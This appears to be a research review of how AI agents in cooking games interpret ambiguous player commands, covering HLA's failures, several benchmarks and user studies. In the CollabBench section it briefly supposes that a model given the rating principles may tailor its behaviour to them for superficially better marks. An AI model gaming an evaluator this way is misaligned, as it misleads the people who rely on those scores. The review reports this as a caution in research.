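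To interpret "one more", the agent must work out what the player wants more of and what number to count from. Here the phrase means a new tomato, whereas "it" might refer to a particular one already mentioned. If the agent has chopped only two of the three tomatoes when the message arrives, the player may want four in total, or may have seen two on the counter and want only the third. With HLA's interpretation prompt, the count always starts from the present, which is reliable only when the agent has finished the earlier job.

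*Common Topics and Coherent Situations* (Kehler, 1994) classifies expressions by whether they leave a gap in the sentence and whether their meaning depends on something earlier. "One more please" has no verb, and the listener can fill the gap with words from the last command. "Do it again" is a complete sentence, so the listener has to find an event for "it" to refer to. An agent that stores the player's words is better equipped to fill the gap than to find the event, since the player may never have described the event in words.

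### One Cathy Soup or two?

After "Cook 2 cathy soup", the player asks, "Can you do it again?" If "it" means the whole job, the agent should cook two more soups. If "it" means cooking a Cathy Soup, one more is enough.

A player who wants both soups again would say "it", as would a player who wants only one, because English speakers often can't use a plural pronoun for events. Nakamura discusses the sentence "Bill stumbled and John stumbled". A speaker can follow this with "It happened quickly", meaning both stumbles, but "They happened quickly" sounds wrong.

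"Do it again" probably means two soups, because the player gave one command that included a number, and the phrase repeats the whole command. A player who wanted a single soup could have said "one more", which is shorter. If only one Cathy Soup order were open, one soup might be the better guess, because a second would earn nothing. In the test, no Cathy Soup order was open, so the order list didn't help.

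Liu and colleagues don't specify which reading they counted as correct. They mention that HLA, even with the correct intention, wasted time before cooking "the second Cathy Soup". That wording fits a repeat of two soups better than a repeat of one.

The choice also affects how hard the command is to carry out. The Quick map has three pots, so with two Cathy Soups already cooking, the agent can start a third immediately. To start a fourth, it has to wait until one of the soups has cooked for 15 seconds and then plate it. On the two-soup reading, an agent could run out of time even if it understood the request perfectly.

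Even two people might disagree about what "do it again" means. Wampler and Wittenberg (2021) observe that reference can be ambiguous when several events are available, and here there are at least three candidates: the first soup, the second soup and the pair. They cite earlier research on pronouns which suggests that describing an event as ongoing ("was cooking") draws attention to the people and things involved, while describing it as completed ("cooked") draws attention to the result or the event as a whole. *Discourse structure affects reference resolution to events in English* confirms that the verb form has an influence and finds that the passage's structure has a major effect too.

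If this also applies to cooking games, the agent's own messages could change what the player means. "Do it again" would more likely mean cooking two more soups if the agent had just said "I've cooked two Cathy Soups", but it might mean cooking one more after "I'm cooking a Cathy Soup". Nobody seems to have tested this in a cooking game.

### When the first job went wrong

"Again" assumes that the first job happened. In a busy kitchen, the agent may have done only part of it.

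| What became of "Cook 2 cathy soup" | What "Can you do it again?" could mean | Soups the agent still has to cook |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooked both | Repeat the job, or cook another | 2 or 1 |
| A fire stopped the agent before it cooked either | Start over | 2 |
| The agent has cooked one so far | Cook the missing one, or finish and then repeat the job | 1 or 3 |
| The agent cooked one and the player cooked the other | Repeat your share, or repeat the whole job | 1 or 2 |

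After the fire, there is no cooking to repeat, so a cooperative listener takes "again" to mean "try again" and cooks two soups instead of four. "It" could also mean putting out the fire, since that was the last thing the agent did. If another pot is now burning, the player probably wants the agent to put that fire out too.

When the agent is halfway through an order for two soups, "do it again" can mean different things even when the kitchen is in the same state, depending on what the player has noticed. A player who sees only one pot in use probably wants the missing soup. A player who has been busy elsewhere may assume that both soups are done and want two more, which would leave the agent with three to cook.

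The half-finished case may well have occurred in the test. If the script waited ten seconds after "Cook 2 cathy soup", as it did before "Chop it again", HLA can't have cooked both soups by then, because chopping the four vegetables takes about nine seconds on the Quick map, not counting walking, mixing or waiting for a language model.

If the player has done some of the cooking, the agent also has to decide whose work "again" refers to. *Agentless Presuppositions and the Semantics of Verbal Roots* (Smith and Yu, 2021) examines a proposal that when a verb takes an object, "again" can presuppose that the event happened before without presupposing that the same person did it. The paper disputes the proposal's account of verbs such as "dance", but "cook" takes an object here. "Cook Cathy Soup again" therefore makes sense even if the player cooked the first one alone. "Can you do it again?" sounds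 more like a request to repeat what the agent itself did. HLA would have trouble with either request because its completion check doesn't count the player's soup, so the first command would still be open.

Interruptions are hard for newer models too. Stoyanchev and colleagues collected 484 messages to a virtual household robot, some sent while the robot was doing a job. The language model's prompt lists the objects under discussion, what the robot is holding, and each step of the previous plan, marked as successful, failed or not attempted. This is much more information than HLA's interpretation stage receives.

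In one exchange, the user tells the robot to move an egg to the counter. The robot picks up the egg and walks to the counter, and the user types, "actually take it to the pot". The model correctly interprets "it" as the egg, but its new plan starts by picking up the egg, which the robot is already holding. The user has to delete that step.

The table shows how often two models produced exactly the right sequence of actions, with ten similar examples in the prompt.

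| When the user spoke | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot idle after finishing a job | 74% | 71% |
| Robot idle after the job ended in failure | 78% | 60% |
| In the middle of a job, after a successful step | 50% | 50% |
| In the middle of a job, after a failed step | 42% | 30% |

When the robot was idle, GPT-5 mini interpreted messages as accurately after a failed job as after a successful one. It was less accurate when part of the old plan remained and it had to decide what to keep.

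Stoyanchev and colleagues let the model continue the old plan by writing a single instruction, which ordinary code expanded into the remaining steps. When the models had to write out every step, accuracy on interruptions after a successful step fell from 50% to 24% for GPT-5 mini and 21% for Qwen3. A cooking agent could handle "again" the same way. The model would only have to identify the job to repeat, and code would copy the soup and the number from a record.

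These figures are rough. Only 39 messages interrupted a job after a successful step and 38 after a failed one. The users were four of the paper's authors, and the system paused after every action so they could type. The scoring was also strict, since picking up the wrong one of two identical potatoes counted as an error. Even when the prompt contained the test message and its answer, GPT-5 mini got only 88% right.

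### HLA's two recorded failures

HLA's Slow Mind turned the request to repeat the two Cathy Soups into "None", and the request for help with another David Soup into "Cook Bob Soup once and Cook Alice Soup once."

GPT-3.5 probably gave the wrong answer about the David Soup because it followed a sample answer in HLA's prompt. The sample answer to an offer to share the cooking is "Cook xxx once and Cook xxx once", and the player's "Help me with that" resembles such an offer. David Soup was missing from the order list, and GPT-3.5 seems to have filled the blanks with soups from the list instead of using the previous intention.

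"None" is harder to explain. As with the complaint about tomatoes, GPT-3.5 didn't follow the instruction to copy questions. The slot for the previous intention may have been empty, which would have left "do it again" with nothing to refer to. The prompt describes that intention as one the agent has already satisfied, and the paper doesn't specify what fills the slot while the first job is still running. An empty slot can't be the whole explanation if the ten-second gap applied throughout, because three tomatoes or a Bob Soup would also have taken about ten seconds or more, and HLA passed at least one of those two follow-ups.

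In a real game, a player might be slow to notice either mistake. After "None", the agent goes back to the open orders, and in the other case it cooks two soups that were probably on the list. Both look like useful work, so the player finds out only when the extra soup doesn't appear.

### What one remembered intention can settle

The only history in the Slow Mind's interpretation prompt is the last satisfied intention, although Liu and colleagues write that the Slow Mind interprets commands "from the full game history". The last satisfied intention is enough to interpret some follow-up commands.

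| What has happened | Next message | Does the last satisfied intention settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has chopped three tomatoes on request | "One more" | Yes |
| The agent has cooked a Bob Soup and repeated it on request | "And again" | Yes, because the rewritten repeat names the soup |
| The agent has chopped three tomatoes, and the player has then asked what the orders are | "One more" | Probably not, because the question is now the last entry |
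| The agent has served an Alice Soup without a command | "Great, do it again" | No, because nobody asked for the soup |
| The agent has suggested chopping onions | "Yes, do that" | No, because the prompt leaves out the agent's messages |
| The agent has started on the wrong soup | "No, the other one" | No, because the agent hasn't finished the job |

In the third row, the question would replace the tomatoes in the slot because HLA counts a question as satisfied at once. A player who asks about the orders between two requests could therefore make "one more" impossible to interpret.

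HLA itself causes the problem in the fifth row. The prompt for its casual chat messages recommends telling the player about future plans, which invites replies such as "Yes, do that". The interpretation stage then receives the reply without the message it answers.

Passing the completion check's log of actions to the interpretation stage would help with "Great, do it again", but not with "now you do it" said after the player chops an onion, because the log leaves out the player's actions.

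### Does the whole conversation help?

A longer memory helps only if the model uses it. In *REI-Bench*, Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025) tested how well language models plan household tasks when the instruction depends on an earlier conversation. In one example, a conversation about baking a potato ended with an instruction to "put a heated one in the sink", and the planner chose a plate. The model identified the potato when the researchers explicitly prompted it to work out what "the heated one" meant, so it could resolve the phrase but failed to do so while also writing a plan.

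The benchmark has 2,700 examples, based on tasks from an existing household simulator. GPT-4o mini wrote the conversations. Each task comes in three wordings. The first names every object, the second uses vague expressions only in the final instruction, and the third uses them everywhere after an object's first mention in the conversation. Jiang and colleagues combined these wordings with three kinds of conversation to create nine levels of difficulty. The first kind is ordinary, the second includes a distracting name such as "Mrs. Rose", and the third also leaves out some useful details.

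Each planner ran on 1,000 of the tasks. Vague wording lowered success by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points, depending on the planner. The distracting names and missing details mattered much less. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with ordinary conversations. "Wrong object" is the share of tasks that failed because the planner missed the right object. In the rewriting method, the model first restates the request as a clear instruction, then plans from it.

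| Wording | Success, planning directly | Success, rewriting first | Wrong object, planning directly | Wrong object, rewriting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object named | 46.9% | 59.0% | 22.6% | 16.8% |
| Vague final instruction | 30.1% | 33.6% | 38.8% | 28.5% |
| Vague almost throughout | 22.1% | 29.3% | 53.9% | 40.1% |

HLA's interpretation stage essentially rewrites the instruction first, so the result supports that part of its design. Rewriting lengthened each planning step by about a quarter, from 474 to 598 milliseconds. Just warning the model that the instruction might be vague did little to improve overall success.

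The largest gain, however, came when the conversation named every object and left little to resolve, so much of the benefit must come from shortening a long conversation to one instruction. With named objects, the conversation was a distraction, and the planner also did well when it received only the final instruction, succeeding 57.7% of the time. With the vaguest wording, the planner needed the conversation, and removing it raised the wrong-object rate to 85.1%.

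Jiang and colleagues chose small models because robots often have limited onboard computing power, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would probably do much better. The benchmark's vague expressions also refer to objects, such as a potato or a pen, so it doesn't show whether a planner can tell one earlier event from another.

### "The third soup order should be cooked"

The other four reference commands are "Cook the first soup in the orders", "Cook the second order now!", "The third soup order should be cooked" and "Please help me cook the last soup order". Apart from the ambiguity of "last", each refers to one soup when the player says it. These commands are difficult to interpret because the list of orders may change before the agent acts.

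Suppose the list on the Quick map reads Alice, Bob, David, Cathy. The player asks for the third order, meaning the David Soup. The team then serves the Alice Soup, the other orders move up, and a new one joins at the end. The third order is now the Cathy Soup, so an agent that kept the words "the third order" and checked the list when it was ready to cook would make the wrong soup.

HLA avoids most of this problem because its interpretation stage replaces the position with a name, "Cook David Soup", when the command arrives, so later changes to the list don't change which soup it cooks. But if the David Soup order then expires, HLA will still cook the soup. A human partner would probably notice that the soup was no longer needed.

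A short gap remains between when the player looks at the list and when HLA reads it. Players who type can close the gap by pausing the game, but players who speak can't. In the volunteers' games on Quick, teams with HLA averaged 117 points, or about seven soups in 100 seconds, so the list changed roughly every 14 seconds. If the gap lasted two seconds, the list would change during about one spoken command in seven. The risk that a command's meaning changes is lower than that, because it would change only if the order that disappeared was at or above the one the player named.

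The test probably didn't cover this. Each command had a fixed order list, so an agent that looked up the third order too late would likely have found the same soup.

### How people keep track together

When two people cook together, each can usually say "again" without much thought, because they have been checking all along that they agree about what happened. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described this process in 1991 and called it grounding. Brennan also worked on an experiment with people and AI models. Its report, *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), explains grounding as seeking and providing evidence about what both partners believe they share.

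People put only as much effort into checking that they understand each other as the purpose requires. Air traffic controllers need to be certain that a pilot has understood, while strangers chatting in a queue don't. The medium also matters, since some kinds of checking are harder when typing than when speaking. In the kitchen, a nod or an "OK" would be enough for one more tomato. Two more soups would tie up two pots, so a cook might say "two Cathys, right?"

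HLA has only some of what this requires. It has no record of the player's actions, and it lacks shared attention because its language models receive no information about where the player is looking. Its chat messages can provide some evidence of understanding by confirming a command or announcing a plan. If HLA misread the request for another David Soup, a message such as "I'll cook Bob and Alice Soup" would show the player the mistake. But HLA doesn't check whether the player has accepted its interpretation, and it handles corrections badly because they usually refer to a job in progress.

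Zeng and colleagues tested whether a recent model could build shared references over time. One partner, the director, saw 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and described them by text chat. The other, the matcher, had the same pictures plus four extras and had to put the right 12 in that order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets. Baskets suit this purpose because most have no obvious name, so partners have to agree on one. One human pair had settled on "scary rodent" for one basket by the third round.

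The AI player was GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off so that it answered quickly. It received the full conversation history. The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of people and AI.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy over the four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | Rose from 80% to over 90% |
| Human and AI | 22 | Started lowest and didn't improve |
| AI and human | 17 | Started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round |
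| AI and AI | 18 | Fell from 92% to 77% |

Human pairs used fewer words with each round. AI pairs used about three times as many words as human pairs in the first round and didn't cut down in later rounds. AI matchers often repeated a whole description back to the director, where a person would type "got it". This looked like understanding, but the matchers sometimes placed the wrong basket anyway. AI directors kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, so a human matcher couldn't rely on a familiar phrase to refer to the same basket.

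Accuracy fell partly because of problems with shared reference and partly because the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which loses points even if the matcher understands every description. Zeng and colleagues also tried GPT-5.2 with more reasoning and found no steady improvement, but they ran each setting at most twice. With low reasoning, accuracy over the four rounds was 100%, 92%, 100% and 92%, which leaves almost no room to improve. At that setting, the model may have identified the baskets well without building common ground the way people do.

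A cooking agent's task is easier in one respect, because every soup and vegetable already has a name. The experiment is more relevant to expressions that players invent as they go. One human director called a basket "the one we worked hard on last time". To understand a similar remark about a soup, an agent would need to remember more than the last command, including which soup had given both players trouble.

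## Which cooking-game benchmarks test commands from people, and what do they show?

Almost no cooking-game benchmarks test commands from people. In the thirty-command test, a script stood in for the player, and most other benchmarks either keep the players silent or have programs talk to each other. In studies where people played with language agents, researchers scored the food and asked the players for their opinions. None of the studies below records, for each message, whether the agent understood what the person wanted.

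### Players who can't talk

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on five layouts of the standard onion-soup game. The same model played both players, and they exchanged no messages. On three of the five layouts, GPT-4 Turbo beat agents trained specially for the game. The models struggled more in Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to work out what a partner's hint means.

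Agashe and colleagues also wrote 198 multiple-choice questions about 66 situations from four games, including 25 situations from Overcooked. For each situation, a model answers one question about the state of the game, one about what its partner intends or needs, and one about the best next action. Models did best on the state of the game and worst on the next action, where some did worse than random guessing. A test of commands could use the same method, since it tests understanding separately from play. But they removed every question with any ambiguity so that each had one clear answer, which would have ruled out a command like "Do it again" after two Cathy Soups.

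*DPMT* tested HLA without commands, with a human partner who followed a fixed strategy. On the Quick map, the paper's own agent averaged 104 points and HLA averaged 87. These scores depend partly on how well an agent interprets its partner's movements, but they don't measure how well it handles language.

In *NestRL*, a language model plays with trained programs and has to write down its prediction of the partner's intention before it plans. Researchers could score this prediction directly, regardless of what happens later in the game. With a human partner, they could score the agent's interpretation of a command in the same way.

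In *DuoCook*, one model controls both players, so there is no separate partner to misunderstand. The five models completed 7.5% to 35.0% of orders, but these rates are not evidence about communication. The "commands" in the benchmark's accuracy figures are each model's own instructions to the game engine, such as where to chop.

The closest thing to a message in this benchmark is a shared notebook. Each player can note what it has seen and where, and the other player reads the notes before every decision. With the notebook, three models scored higher and two scored lower, but none of the changes was statistically reliable. Each condition had only one game per map, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

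### Programs that talk to each other

In *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a chef and an assistant must talk to complete each task. Only the chef has the recipe, and only the assistant can reach the ingredients and the chopping board. They share only a counter, so the chef has to ask for what it needs. The benchmark has 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. Ten language models each attempted every task ten times, with the same model in both roles and a time limit of 1.5 times the shortest possible time.

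The last column below is a calculation, not a result from the paper. It shows GPT-4o's expected success rate if each of the assistant's actions had been as reliable as at level 1 (about 97%) and nothing else could go wrong.

| Level | Actions needed from the assistant | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o at level 1 reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| 2 | 5 | 86% | 76% | 86% |
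| 3 | 7 | 68% | 56% | 81% |
| 4 | 9 | 34% | 22% | 76% |
| 5 | 12 | 2% | 4% | 69% |
| 6 | 17 | 4% | 6% | 59% |

If GPT-4o had failed more often only because the tasks got longer, its success rate at level 6 would have been 59%. The actual rate was lower, so the individual steps must also have become less reliable. Ten people working in pairs, with the same information on a screen, were nearly perfect at every level. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table can't show how a current model would do.

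Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the level 3 tasks. They started four models partway through saved games, gave them the record of earlier events, and tested five successive requests to the assistant: fetch the vegetable, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the slices and put them on the counter. All the models did well on the first request and worse on later ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B increasingly asked for a step too early or asked again for one the assistant had already done.

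To check whether the models were just bad at breaking a recipe into actions, the researchers rewrote the recipe with one action per line. Performance improved but still declined from step to step. They then moved each later action to the top of the recipe, and most of the decline disappeared. They conclude that models favour whatever comes early in a sequence and lose track of context in long chains of actions. The last experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because a model that always favoured the top line would also improve, even if it couldn't track how far the cooking had got. Either fault would make it harder for a model to follow a command such as "one more".

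Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making them. This is mildly encouraging for human players, because a person who gives the commands takes over the task the models were worse at.

The benchmark's way of marking requests and responses is unusual and affects what counts as a misunderstanding. It compares a player's actions with a reference list of correct ones:

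TES = (1 + β²)D / (m + β²n)

TES stands for trajectory efficiency score. D is the number of reference steps that the player has completed in the right order, m is the length of the reference list, n is the number of actions taken, and β is 0.95. Useless actions increase n and lower the score. Suppose the reference list has five steps for chopping tofu and passing it over. After doing the first three steps correctly, the assistant has a score of 0.74. If it then picks up the chopped tofu, the score rises to 0.88, but if it picks up an egg, the score falls to 0.66. A response counts as correct if it raises the score.

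A response is correct when it advances the recipe, whether or not it matches the request. In one game, the chef asked the assistant to cut a pumpkin but forgot to say to put it on the board first. The assistant added the missing step and passed. In another, the chef made a similar mistake with an eggplant, and the assistant copied the request exactly and failed. This scoring method is reasonable for teamwork, but an assistant that misread a bad request and happened to do the right thing would also pass.

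The requests are hard to misread because the chef must also write each one as a formal action that names the object and the place, such as picking up an apple from the ingredient dispenser, alongside the chat message. The chef can't replace those names with phrases such as "that one" or "again".

The AI chefs in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) can also talk to each other, but they receive no messages from a person. They are instructed to look for stalls, detours and repeated patterns in each other's recent movements, and to use these when deciding what to do or say.

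### Simulated people with personalities

*CollabBench* (2026) comes closer to human commands by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, imitate different kinds of people. The researchers gave each simulated player a profile combining "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness, and checked that the player's reasoning and actions matched it. The cooking game has five layouts with fifteen profiles each, and the partners can send messages.

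Scores in the cooking game were 23.1% lower with these varied partners than with standard ones. The drop may have little to do with misunderstanding, because a player who hesitates or avoids communicating will slow the team down even if the agent understands every message. Teams with such players did worse in the benchmark's other game, which involves finding household objects.

Besides the game score, DeepSeek-V3.1 rates each agent's helpfulness and trustfulness. Helpfulness covers whether the agent understands what the player intends, and trustfulness covers whether it reliably interprets and carries out instructions. The table shows results with the agent in the first of the two player positions. In the last row, GPT-5.2 also received its partner's profile and the principles behind the ratings.

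| Agent's model | Game score | Helpfulness | Trustfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 135.5 | 1.37 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 136.5 | 1.79 | 2.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 135.2 | 1.63 | 2.89 |
| GPT-5.2 with the extra information | 143.5 | 2.68 | 3.84 |

The first three models have almost the same game score but different marks for helpfulness. The extra information raised GPT-5.2's helpfulness by 64% and its game score by only 6%. In the second position, its helpfulness also rose, but its game score fell slightly. A model that has the marking principles can tailor its behavior to them, so part of the improvement may be superficial. Even so, an agent's treatment of its partner can evidently change a lot with little effect on its game score.

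The marks are only a rough guide to how well an agent understands commands. Trustfulness also covers stable and timely responses, so a slow agent can lose marks for a command it understood. The same model plays the human and judges the agent, so it may have the same blind spots in both roles.

The researchers tested their agents with 15 real people, but only in the household game. Each person played with three versions of a small model: the original, one trained only to finish quickly, and one trained to be a good partner as well. Both trained versions took far fewer steps than the original. The participants described the version trained only for speed as efficient but cold and rated it well below the other, a difference that step counts mostly don't capture.

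### Real people in the kitchen

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how messaging affects a team made up of a person and an agent. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. They recruited 80 people at a university to make burgers with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, and kept the data from 68. Both the person and the agent could send messages in one group, only the person could in another, only the agent could in a third, and neither could in the fourth.

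Each person played three games with an agent that inferred the player's habits and plans, and three with an agent that didn't. The table gives the average of the players' best scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Who could send messages | People | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 (26.2) | 165.0 (35.0) |
| Human only | 17 | 175.6 (19.2) | 168.5 (22.8) |
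| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 (22.8) | 169.7 (27.2) |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 (25.6) | 180.8 (18.1) |

Silent teams scored highest, beating the lowest-scoring teams, which could talk in both directions, by 13 to 16 points. That is about one burger, since burgers earned 15 to 25 points. Two-way teams also averaged 0.77 more failures, such as missed orders and fires, than teams in which only the human could send messages.

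Misread commands can't explain much of this, because people sent very few. Most of those who could send messages averaged fewer than one a game. To send one, a player had to leave the keyboard controls and click a button with the mouse, and participants complained that this got in the way of playing. Most of those who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what the agent did instead. Some also noticed that the agent's words and actions didn't match. Still, some players used the messages to avoid jobs that the agent said it was already doing.

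The buttons also removed most of the difficulty of interpreting language. Players chose from 11 fixed messages, most of them in the form "We need" followed by an ingredient, a plate or a burger. "We need lettuce" is still an indirect request that doesn't specify a quantity, but players couldn't use nicknames or say "except tomato" or "do it again". The result gives good reason to doubt that more communication always helps a busy team, but it doesn't show what would happen if people could speak.

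The agent with theory of mind didn't significantly improve the scores, but players agreed more strongly that it understood them. They judged this mainly by how well its actions fitted with theirs, so an agent could get a good rating for understanding without interpreting any messages.

In a 2025 study, many of the same researchers tested DPT-Agent, which infers a partner's plans from behaviour and acts without waiting for instructions. Zhang and colleagues recruited 71 students and kept the data from 68, of whom 36 played on one map and 32 on another. Each student played two games of about two minutes with each of four agents, all based on GPT-4o mini, and then ranked the agents. An agent earned four preference points for each first place and one for each last place.

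| Agent | Score, map 1 | Score, map 2 | Preference points, map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 | 115.0 | 63 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 | 119.7 | 73 |
| DPT-Agent without theory of mind | 103.2 | 152.0 | 95 |
| Full DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 | 89 |

An agent can apparently be a useful partner without commands. But on the second map, players slightly preferred the version with the lower score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players liked a partner that did more of the work, since that version completed 62% of the key steps, compared with 59% for the full agent. The theory-of-mind part added about 8 points on each map, but the standard errors were roughly as large, so the gain may be due to chance.

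### Would a misread command show in the score?

| Study | Partner | Language between players | What the researchers scored | Would a misread command show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agashe and colleagues | Same model or another program | None | Soups, answers to questions | No commands to misread |
| *DPMT* | Person with a fixed strategy | None | Team score | No commands to misread |
| *DuoCook* | Same model | Shared notes in one condition | Orders, score, valid actions | No commands to misread |
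| Sun and colleagues | Same model | Chat with formal requests | Success, progress, requests and responses | Only if it held up the recipe |
| *CollabBench* | Simulated person | Free messages | Team score, a model's marks | Perhaps in the marks, mixed with other faults |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Person | Buttons one way, short sentences the other | Team score, failures, ratings | Only if it cost points or annoyed the player |
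| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Person | None needed | Team score, share of work, rankings | No commands to misread |

When a person gives the commands, the team score may not reflect a misunderstanding, because the player can make up for it. If the agent chops a tomato instead of an onion, the player can chop the onion and serve the soup a few seconds late. As long as the order is still open, the team gets full points, and the mistake shows only in the player's extra work.

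A small loss would also be hard to detect. Scores in the 2024 experiment had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that much variation, researchers need about 44 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, and nearly 400 in each to detect a 5-point difference. The experiment had 16 to 18 people in each group. Having the same people play with both agents would reduce the number of people needed, but a mistake that wastes a few seconds would still be easy to miss.

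The opposite problem arises when the player asks for something unwise. In the 2024 burger game, serving a burger that nobody ordered loses the team 10 points. If a player misreads the order list and asks for such a burger, an agent that obeys lowers the score. A researcher who looked only at the score would prefer an agent that misunderstood the request and worked on the real orders.

| Player's request | Agent's response | Likely effect on the team score | Did the agent understand? |
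|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Carries it out | Rises | Yes |
| Sensible | Misreads it, and the player makes up for it | Hardly changes | No |
| Unwise | Carries it out | Falls | Yes |
| Unwise | Misreads it and works on the orders | Rises | No |
| Unwise | Points out the problem and works on the orders | Rises | Yes |

There is still a good case for scoring outcomes. Players want the soup served, and an agent that understands every word but burns the food doesn't help them. Points are also objective, whereas scoring an agent's interpretation of an ambiguous command requires someone to decide what the command meant. A strict interpretation score might penalise the assistant that added the missing step for the pumpkin, although most chefs would welcome that step.

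The case for scoring interpretation is that a developer can't tell from a low team score what to fix, because the partner's skill, the agent's speed and the order list also affect it. A player may also have a good reason for a request that looks unwise, such as preparing for the next order. And the team score can count a game as a success even when the player did extra work to keep correcting the agent.

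A study of misread commands has to put the interpretation score first, because the team score can go up when the agent misunderstands. The outcome is still worth recording to show which misunderstandings matter. Both are practical to collect, since HLA already records its interpretation of each command and the 2024 experiment recorded every game for replay. Researchers could show players the replay straight after the game, pause it at each command and ask what they had wanted. Some players won't remember exactly what they meant by "one more", but their answers would be better evidence than the number of soups.

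## When a command is ambiguous, should the agent guess or ask?

In a fast kitchen, an agent should usually act on its best guess and say what it is doing. A question is worth the delay mainly when a wrong guess would waste a lot of work, such as by ruining a whole soup. Guessing makes more sense the more the agent can learn by watching. If a player says "pass me one more" while chopping lettuce, the lettuce is a clue to which soup they are making and therefore what they need.

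### Working backwards from words and movements

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an agent called CLIPS that uses both kinds of clue. CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal and has planned how both partners will reach it. The person carries out their own share of the plan and may mention a few steps of the agent's share. The agent then works backwards to the goal. In simplified form, the rule is

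P(g | movements, words) ∝ P(g) × P(movements | g) × P(words | g)

P(g) is the prior probability of goal g, before the agent has any clues. The tests gave every goal the same prior. P(movements | g) is high when the person's steps lead efficiently towards g, with some allowance for mistakes. To estimate P(words | g), CLIPS lists short commands that would summarise the plan for g. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to express those commands in the words the agent received.

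The agent leaves its own movements out of the calculation. If it counted having stood still, it might conclude that the person had chosen a goal that needed no help.

CLIPS doesn't simply pick the most probable goal. It chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

a* = argmin Σ P(g | movements, words) × C(a, g)

C(a, g) is the cost of reaching g if the agent starts with a, and the sum runs over all the goals.

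The same method would work in the cooking game. The probabilities and times in the following example are invented. Four orders are open: two for Alice Soup, one for Bob Soup and one for Cathy Soup. The agent has just passed the player a chopped tomato for an earlier soup. The player starts chopping a lettuce and says, "pass me one more."

| Player's next soup | Needed from the agent | Prior | Chance of chopping lettuce | Chance of these words | Product | Probability |
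|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Soup | Onion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 31% |
| Bob Soup | Tomato | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.050 | 63% |
| Cathy Soup | Tomato | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.005 | 6% |

The wording makes a tomato more likely, because a player who wanted an onion would probably have named it. Adding up the rows gives a 69% chance of a tomato and a 31% chance of an onion. Without the lettuce, the chance of a tomato would have been 80%. Watching the player makes the agent less sure here, because the lettuce almost rules out one of the two soups that need a tomato.

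Suppose passing a chopped vegetable takes two seconds. If the agent passes the wrong one, the player spends a second putting it aside, and the agent then passes the other.

| State of the kitchen | Expected time, tomato first | Expected time, onion first |
|---|---|---|
| Both vegetables chopped | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Onion chopped, tomato still needs 6 s of work | 8.9 s | 8.2 s |

In the second kitchen, the agent should pass the onion first even though the player probably wants a tomato, because trying the onion takes so little effort. The calculation assumes the agent will know which ingredient the player wants after its first attempt. CLIPS makes a similar simplification, choosing each action as if its uncertainty were about to disappear. This keeps the calculation short but gives the agent no reason to ask a question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave question-asking to future work.

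The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. The player wants one of four gems, and the agent helps by fetching coloured keys or unlocking doors. The researchers also showed the same problems to 100 people, 15 each, and asked them what the player wanted and how the agent should help.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the right help chosen |
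|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The person's words were a better clue than their movements, and using both was considerably better than using words alone. In a household simulator, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", so the agent has to work out how many to bring from the number of plates. CLIPS chose all the help needed in the 25 household problems, but also some that wasn't needed.

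These scores probably make CLIPS look better than it is. In the tests of how much its help sped up the work, a program played the person and planned for both partners, as CLIPS assumes a person does. Real players may change their minds or say something that doesn't fit their plan. GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, received only the final picture of each scene, and newer models have long since replaced it.

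### When watching isn't enough

Some requests remain unclear no matter how closely the agent watches. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) presents 10,000 simulated episodes in which a robot watches a person do housework and then receives a request. In one, the person takes fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the countertop and asks for "that one on the table". The table holds a rag, a knife and a cooked burger. The robot should bring the knife, because the person is about to slice the fruit.

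The episodes come in four levels. A level 1 request is clear. At level 2, the person's earlier actions make clear what they want. At level 3, the robot also has to consider why the person chose those words. For example, if the only coat in the room is on the sofa and there are books everywhere, "pass that from the sofa" probably means a book, since someone who wanted the coat wouldn't need to say where it was. Level 4 requests stay ambiguous even after this reasoning.

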